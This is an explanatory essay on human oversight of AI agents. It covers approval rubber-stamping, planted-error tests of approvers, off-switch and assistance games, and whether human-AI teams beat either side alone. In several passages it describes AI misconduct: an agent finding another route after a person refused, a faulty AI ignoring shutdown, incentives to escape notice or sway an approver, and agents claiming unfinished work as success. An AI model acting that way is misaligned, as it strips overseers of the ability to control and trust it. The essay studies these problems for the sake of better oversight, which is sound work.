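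The operator held two roles. The car kept driving by default, so for driving in general the operator had an optional override. But Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking, so the car could not make an emergency stop without the operator, which made the operator a required partner in emergency braking. A required approver normally gets a request, but this operator got none, and the car's default was to keep going, which is the dangerous choice when somebody is in the road.

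A working brake pedal is of little use to someone who isn't watching the road, as this crash shows, but a single crash is not enough to estimate how often such operators fail. If the car had braked by itself and let the operator override it, she would not have had to notice anything. It might still have braked too late, because the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the crash.

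### How people answer AI agents

Many AI coding agents ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 per cent.

The high approval rate may reflect rubber-stamping, but it alone can't prove it, because careful and careless people both approve nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless. The clerk in the example catches 70 per cent of wrong payments and rejects some good ones, but still approves 96.6 per cent of the payments read.

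Telling them apart requires planting a request that a careful person would refuse. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

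The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated check to replace manual approval. But even if real users did four times as well, they would catch only 54 per cent, below the 59 per cent threshold. The experiment did not include anyone who held only a veto, so it doesn't show that a veto would have worked better.

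People's habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent.

Several of Yu and colleagues' findings point towards habituation. Approval rates were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, and the typical size of the changes stayed about the same. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. These findings do not prove habituation, however, because Yu and colleagues had no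 direct measure of code quality. The agents may have improved, and commenting less could be a sensible response to better code.

As they gain experience, many users of Claude Code in effect replace required approval with a veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

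Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They are some evidence of it, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate doesn't establish how many dangerous actions people would catch. Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt.

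Some people give up on approval because the requests are useless to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request did not give them enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything inside the script.

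According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer only one alternative, an AI reviewer over which users may have little or no control. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands that the testers saw. Users can now override most actions but don't have to approve them. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user's approval is required again.

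Whether that makes users safer depends on how carefully they would otherwise have checked. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the reviewer was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

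### Confirm first or undo later

A user can also override a system after it has acted. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises a person's medicine and records that they have taken it. One version waited for the user to confirm each record. Another made the record at once but offered an undo button. The third was fully automatic, with no confirmation step or undo button.

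Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 preferred undo, 12 preferred confirmation and 3 preferred full automation. Confirmation and undo both scored significantly higher than full automation on control, safety and overall satisfaction, but the preferences for confirmation and undo did not differ significantly. Some older people interviewed favoured full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands made every extra button a burden.

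The participants used empty containers or placebos, and the study measured what they thought of the system, so it can't establish which version would catch more mistakes. An undo button can completely correct a mistaken record but can't bring back a swallowed pill, so You and Zhou suggest immediate undo or review for routine actions with serious consequences, and confirmation beforehand for rare ones.

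The payments agent could use the same division. A clerk can reverse a wrong entry in the accounts, so being able to undo it is enough. But money sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to require approval before it leaves. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If a company could reliably identify such actions, it could hold them for approval without asking about the rest.

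### Asking less often about more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. An agent that refers five hundred actions a day to a person may be less safe than one that refers five, because each request uses up attention and encourages rubber-stamping. This conclusion comes from modelling, but it fits the results of the planted commands.

Suppose the company sends the clerk only the 100 riskiest of the 1,000 payments, and these include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With fewer to read, the clerk reads them all and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Three wrong payments get past the clerk and five go out unseen, for a total of eight, compared with 5.4 when every payment needed approval. But the clerk reads one ninth as many payments, and no payment is left waiting to be read. If the company sorts by size as well as risk, the five that go out unseen should be small.

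The result depends on which actions are classed as risky, and people don't fully agree on that. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.52 out of 1.

Larger requests may also get more thought. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it puts to them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree about, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much more carefully they review it. Still, a plan shows the user where the agent is heading, which a single command may not. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch.

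*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also supports grouping actions, because the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, the payments agent might ask the clerk to approve a change to a supplier's bank details on Monday and a routine payment to that supplier on Tuesday. Each request looks harmless, but together they could send the money to a thief. Tuesday's request would be better if the agent told the clerk that €9,000 is about to go to an account the company has never paid.

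However, fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded its instructions. Those who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions.

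Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the approval requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. For most rules, people chose to be asked each time, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't establish why their results differed. The study was also short, and people approving 18 actions had little time to get tired, so standing rules might do better over a long working day.

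The wording and the consequence clearly mattered. Among people who had to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. One software practitioner interviewed for the paper had refused several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the intended limit. A refusal should therefore tell the agent what the person objects to. Otherwise, if a clerk refuses the use of one account, the agent may try another.

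### Checking the approver

A company could also check its approvers, starting with its existing records. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for people who disagree with the agent less as the day goes on. If a bank claims that people approve an agent's actions but the logs show reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would treat the claim as false.

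Such records are easy to misread. In the study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues, the typical time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments fell. The most likely explanation is that the proposals spent longer in a queue, so the company would need to measure reading time separately. A low rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because even the careful clerk had a 96.6 per cent approval rate.

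People can also game the records. A clerk who must spend 30 seconds on each invoice can leave it open without reading it, and one who must reject 3 per cent can reject a few harmless invoices. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could repurpose to judge staff. The records are most useful for choosing what to inspect. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and that teams rotate reviewers.

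Planted errors provide more direct evidence, because the company knows the right answer. It could slip fake invoices into the clerk's pile, make sure no money can move if the clerk approves one, and count how many the clerk catches. Mitchell and colleagues would use a miss as a signal for a break, a change of task or more training.

One or two fakes are too few to measure how often the clerk catches errors. If the clerk catches 14 out of 20, the observed rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. The company would need about 100 fakes to distinguish a clerk who catches 70 per cent from one who catches 59. It should spread them over many months, since 100 fakes among 1,000 real payments would give the clerk six times as many wrong invoices to find as usual. A clerk who expects fakes may also read more carefully, which would improve the work but make the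 measurement unreliable.

The fakes must also resemble the agent's real mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often the checker misses independently planted ones. If the clerk misses 30 per cent of the fakes but 45 per cent of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 1.5, and the test with fakes overstates how well the clerk catches the agent's errors. This could happen if the agent tends to make mistakes that look right, such as a plausible amount on the wrong invoice.

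A person who sees the agent's answer first may start to miss the same errors it does. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest having people record their own answer before they see the agent's. For example, the clerk could type the amount from the original invoice before the screen shows the amount the agent read. This takes time on every payment, so it makes most sense for large ones, where one missed error can cost more than a month of the clerk's wages.

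## How an AI should act when it depends on what a person knows

Planted errors test how well the clerk answers, but the result also depends on whether the agent asks. The clerk may know that the company is withholding payments to a supplier over a dispute, while the agent sees only a valid invoice. The agent could pay, ask the clerk, or wait and watch which invoices the clerk sets aside. *Assistance games* are a mathematical model of this choice.

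### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based the model on an older technique, in which a machine watches a person and infers what reward the person is pursuing. In their version the person is a player too. The human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The game is

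M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the AI (the superscript R stands for "robot").
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that fixes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ.
- R is the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ.
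- P₀ is the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

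If the robot learned nothing from the human, its best choice would be to make 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. If it knew θ, it could make 90 of the better kind whenever that kind was worth more than 5/9 each, raising its average reward to about 67.8. Learning θ is therefore worth up to 17.8 to the pair, and a robot that could ask should be willing to give up some production to ask.

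The human also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that staples are much better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

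A system that assumes people are only doing their jobs will misread those who are trying to show it something. If a clerk pays one disputed invoice by hand and deliberately leaves the next unpaid, the system should treat the difference as information.

The robot depends on the human only weakly, since it could make 50 of each with no information. The shared reward makes asking worthwhile but does not require it.

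### The value of waiting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to study when an AI should let a person stop it. The AI has one action in mind and doesn't know whether the human would benefit from it. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. Despite the game's name, waiting amounts to required approval, since nothing happens until the human answers, but the AI chooses whether to give the human that role.

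Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, and the human can tell which. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, the choices compare like this:

| The AI's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and the human never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
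| Wait, and the human errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

If the human is wrong with probability e, the average from waiting is 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e. This is more than the average of 2 from acting only when e is below 0.4. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, the same algebra gives the condition e < 1 − p. When the stakes are equal, the AI should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

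A person who makes more mistakes than an AI agent can still be worth waiting for if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a clerk reads every payment, catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. If 20 payments in 1,000 are wrong, the clerk stops 14 of them but also rejects about 20 good ones. That leaves about 26 mistakes, compared with 20 if the agent acts alone. Waiting for the clerk is still worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a wrongly rejected one.

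### When the AI becomes certain

Waiting for a human who never errs is never worse than acting, however confident the AI is. If the human sometimes errs, the AI has less reason to wait as its confidence grows. For example, an AI that is 99 per cent sure its action is good should wait only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for an AI with no doubt, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

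That can be the right result. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the best alternative by

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely the human's answers follow the action's real value. The second term is what the human and the AI would lose if the human overruled at random.

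Making an AI permanently unsure could keep it waiting, but it would then ignore good evidence and make worse proposals. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person and the AI did best together when the AI was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and extra doubt did more harm when the AI had more actions to choose from.

Some critics object that an AI's uncertainty about what people want is temporary, and that once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may even have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the AI can learn only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

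Their defenders can reply that an AI that had really learned what people want would rarely need stopping. That is fair, but an AI can also become certain of something false, so who is right depends on how likely the AI's starting assumptions are to be correct.

### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which a programming error leads an AI to ignore the human's recommendation. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on θ. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so an AI with the error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 in one case out of twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human and the AI can gain on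 average from the other cases.

An off switch that the AI may choose to ignore doesn't help, because the AI wrongly calculates that obeying is a mistake. Being unsure about θ doesn't help either, since the risky action looks better to the AI for every θ. If a separate piece of code always obeys the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down the AI if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the loss comes back if the AI can find a route to its goal where the switch doesn't work.

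Carey argues for relying on one small, verified module that obeys shutdown commands, because designers are more likely to build that module correctly than to get every belief an AI might need right. For payments, a bank that rejects unapproved transfers serves this role. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every setting. It proposes separate rewards ranked in a fixed order, with safety above the task.

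Leaving something out of the AI's model has a similar effect to making an error in it. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), an AI whose model lacks some of the features people care about obeys too little, while one with irrelevant extra features obeys more. If the payments agent has no concept of a dispute, it may attribute the clerk's refusals to carelessness. Including irrelevant features is therefore a safer mistake than leaving out relevant ones.

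*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that there may be no true θ to find. If some human values can't be measured against each other, no single reward function describes what a person wants, so none of the functions the AI is considering can be correct. This matters less for invoices than for large social choices, though a clerk and a finance director may still disagree about whether to pay a struggling supplier early.

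### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

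| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore sometimes has the AI act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and there is no conflict of interest.

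If the AI could also tell the person which code it had, the person could allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average reward of 2, and the AI could always wait. An approval screen that shows everything relevant removes this reason to bypass the approver. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the best policy defer *less*. The pair's average reward doesn't fall when this happens, so a company that measured only results would not notice that its approver was deciding less often.

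### An assistant that watches

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human player and an AI build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. With ten types of block on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, there are more than 10^400 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

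With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because nearly every guess early in training was wrong and lost a point. In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible actions.

With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and saved four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. The imitator was a weak comparison because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test the full training method behind most chatbots.

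The assistant can't ask in words, so it learns by watching. When it built some walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra row. An assistant in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) learned to ask without language by moving into its partner's view. The partner answered by stepping towards an object only if the assistant should collect it.

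*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of an assistance game. Their results approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policy achieves. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and ordinary tasks may allow much better results.

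### When a question is worth asking

Language-model agents can ask in words, but every question takes someone's time. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a formula from decision theory to this choice. In plain notation, the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = E_y[max_a E(U | a, y)] − max_a E(U | a)

where y is the answer, a is the action the agent then takes and U is how well things turn out. The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. In the off-switch example, a perfectly reliable answer raises the average from 2 to 6, so it is worth asking if the interruption costs less than 4.

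Many systems instead ask questions until their uncertainty falls below some threshold. This can waste questions, because an answer may reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent does. For example, if the payments agent learned the supplier's founding date, it would still pay the same amount to the same account.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this calculation. A language model lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would answer each possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. On simulated kitchen tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many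 questions.

REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a system that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched that system while asking one-eleventh as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, which is appropriate when mistakes are easy to undo. Language models played all the users, so we don't yet know how well REVOIR predicts real people. The experiments also revealed a problem with ordinary reasoning models, which asked fewer questions when set to think harder. They appear to have used the extra effort to improve their answer to what they assumed the user meant.

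The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, any clarification led to worse results than never asking. None of the leading models they observed asked at the best time. Some asked too often, in 52 per cent of sessions, and others never asked.

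Agents may fail to ask for help even when they have evidence that they should. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 19,371 runs by eight frontier models on coding tasks, including many that became impossible without outside help. In nearly every such run the agent came across enough evidence of this, yet 34.0 per cent of these runs continued until the budget was used up. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7 per cent. In their requests, agents reliably named the obstacle but often left out what they had already done and checked, so the person still had to work that out.

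Training can improve this judgement too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), by Scale AI, points out that ordinary tests give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. When the company's researchers rewarded a mid-sized model for asking well, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

### Several agents and one person

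A question that is worthwhile for one agent may delay another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, ask the person for it, or continue with work that doesn't need it.

Searching becomes less promising with every failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an old invoice contains the budget code, and that each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the code if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to about 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the invoice does not contain the code.

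An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, since it loses no time waiting for the clerk to answer. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule which ranks each agent's question in isolation is optimal, because the effect of answering one depends on which others are waiting. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions there are, but people who face a stream of requests often become less careful.

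### What approval and a veto reward

In an assistance game, the AI gains only when the human benefits. A company might instead reward its payments agent for every transfer that goes through. Let v be the probability that a clerk checks a transfer in time, and y the probability that a clerk who checks it lets it through. A transfer that needs approval goes through with probability vy. A transfer that the clerk can only veto goes through with probability 1 − v(1 − y), because it is stopped only if the clerk checks it and objects.

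Such an agent gains equally from raising y under both arrangements, so it has a reason to influence the clerk's judgement either way. The arrangements differ in the effect of v. When approval is required, the agent gains if the clerk looks, because an unanswered request is a failure. When the clerk has only a veto, silence is a success, so the agent also has a reason to escape notice. Carey's faulty AI, which takes the route without a working switch, is an extreme case of this incentive.

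Causal diagrams are a general way to find such incentives. A designer draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. If a path runs from the AI's choices through the clerk's answer to the AI's reward, the AI has an incentive to control the answer. Carey and Everitt used models of this kind to define several forms of accepting human correction, as Garber and colleagues describe.

An AI that has an incentive won't necessarily act on it, but training on people's approval can teach it to. Developers train most chatbots partly on human ratings, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters sometimes reward unhelpful answers that look good. Flattery is a mild form of this problem, since an answer can please a rater without being right. Garber and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such training can favour work with hidden flaws when raters see only part of what the AI did. In the coding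 runs by Chen and colleagues, some agents that could not finish claimed a success that the record didn't support, so a person who relied on that claim could have approved unfinished work.

Assistance games reduce this incentive by tying the reward to θ instead of to the person's "yes". For a coding assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest scoring the finished program on tests that the user can't see, so the assistant gets no reward for convincing the user that a bad program is good. The details of the reward also matter. In one of their Minecraft experiments, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the human from building. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that, even with a shared reward, an AI in an assistance game can have a reason to interfere with what the human observes when the human sees only part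 of the situation.

A company that can't redesign its agent's training can still remove some of the ways the agent influences the clerk. If the clerk's screen shows the original invoice, taken directly from the mail server, the agent's summary has less influence on the clerk's answer. If the bank notifies the clerk of every pending transfer, the agent can't control whether the clerk hears about it.

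## Whether people and AI do better together than apart

A clerk who can see the original invoice and every pending transfer is well placed to judge what the agent proposes, but the two together may not make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare a human-AI team with the human alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an advantage over the human alone *human augmentation* and an advantage over the better of the two *human-AI synergy*. Suppose a clerk catches 70 per cent of forged invoices alone and 80 per cent with an AI agent's help, while the agent alone would catch 90 per cent. This is human augmentation but not human-AI synergy, because the company would catch more forgeries by using the agent alone.

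Many studies compare only people with and without AI, so they can't show whether the team does better than the AI alone. A company using such a system has a similar problem, because it sees only the team's results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) recommends redoing a sample of tasks with the human alone and with the AI alone, and keeping the team only if it beats both. Since redoing work costs money, the paper derives a rule for choosing the sample. The rule favours tasks whose missing results are hard to predict, and it gives more of the sample to whichever of the two comparisons is harder to settle. Other things being equal, a task that costs four times as much to redo should be half as likely to be chosen.

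### When the clerk and the agent disagree

Suppose the agent and the clerk each label invoices as genuine or forged. The agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the clerk 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 invoices, on average:

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 72 | 18 |
| Agent wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the agent disagree on 26 invoices, and the agent is right about 18 of those, or 69 per cent. The team gets the 72 that both have right, plus however many of the 26 it settles correctly. It therefore beats the agent only if it settles more than 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly. Even if it settled them all correctly, it would reach only 98 per cent, because both get the other two invoices wrong.

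If the clerk settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, the team would get 85 right, five more than the clerk alone. A team can therefore beat its human member without any skill at combining the two opinions.

Beating the agent is much harder. A clerk who never gives up a right answer starts with 80 right answers and must accept more than 10 of the agent's 18 corrections. For each right answer the clerk gives up, the clerk must accept one more correction.

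Assuming independent errors is generous, because a well-made forgery may fool both the person and the agent. If both were wrong about six invoices instead of two, they would disagree on only 18, the agent would be right about 14 of those (78 per cent), and the ceiling on the team's accuracy would fall to 94 per cent. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes both the correlation between errors and how well confidence tracks correctness in its bounds on team performance.

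Confidence matters because the team can use it to decide whose answer to accept. Suppose the agent marks 20 of the 100 invoices as doubtful, and these contain 8 of its 10 errors. If the clerk decides those 20 and is still right 80 per cent of the time, the team gets 94 right, 78 from the agent and 16 from the clerk. The clerk is then a required partner for a fifth of the invoices and never sees the rest.

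*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this with an experiment using AIs that were all 66 per cent accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's when the AI's confidence separated the answers better.

### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested humans alone, AI alone and the two as a team. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, so that studies using different scores could be pooled. On average, teams did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

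The loss came from tasks in which people chose among set options, where teams fell short by 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, teams did better by 0.19. That gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. The difference may arise because creative work includes routine parts that people can hand over to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the human and the AI each made the whole decision and the human then made the final choice.

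It mattered even more who was better alone. When the human was, teams beat both members by 0.46, and when the AI was, teams lost to it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

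"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" hypothesizes that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems reviewed, so a person who judged the AI's answers poorly could make the results much worse. If the pattern lasts, better AI will mean fewer tasks like classifying birds, where people and AI did better together, and more like detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI did better alone.

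### Doctors with newer models

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automates the same three researchers' earlier method, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and update the averages. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. As in the earlier analysis, teams did better than humans alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (by 0.35).

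The loss is less certain than the gain, since only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The gain over humans may be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

Doctors working with AI can diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 57.5 per cent for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

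In the trial, doctors corrected 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Only one of 69 answers that began right became wrong after a bad suggestion, so these doctors showed little automation bias. They did worse than GPT-5 because they rejected too many good suggestions, and they would have had to accept roughly four in five to match it.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomised study of 101 American generalists, who wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored lower than plans written by leading models alone. When doctors used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case and left out many of its appropriate suggestions.

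The doctors' plans combined with every GPT-5.4 suggestion would have scored higher than either alone, so each included things the other had missed. Part of the gap may reflect how much people write, because the scoring penalised omissions strictly. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors may not see all the counselling and follow-up as their job.

In a talk reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard said that AI assistance brought no average improvement among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, because they made the same mistake of giving the AI's output too little weight. He proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and doctors read the rest, the arrangement that gave 94 per cent in the invoice example.

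Not every study finds that teams do clearly worse than AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4 system compared its own assessment with the doctor's and commented on where they differed. Doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent with it and 75 per cent without it. The AI alone scored slightly higher than the teams, but the difference was not statistically significant.

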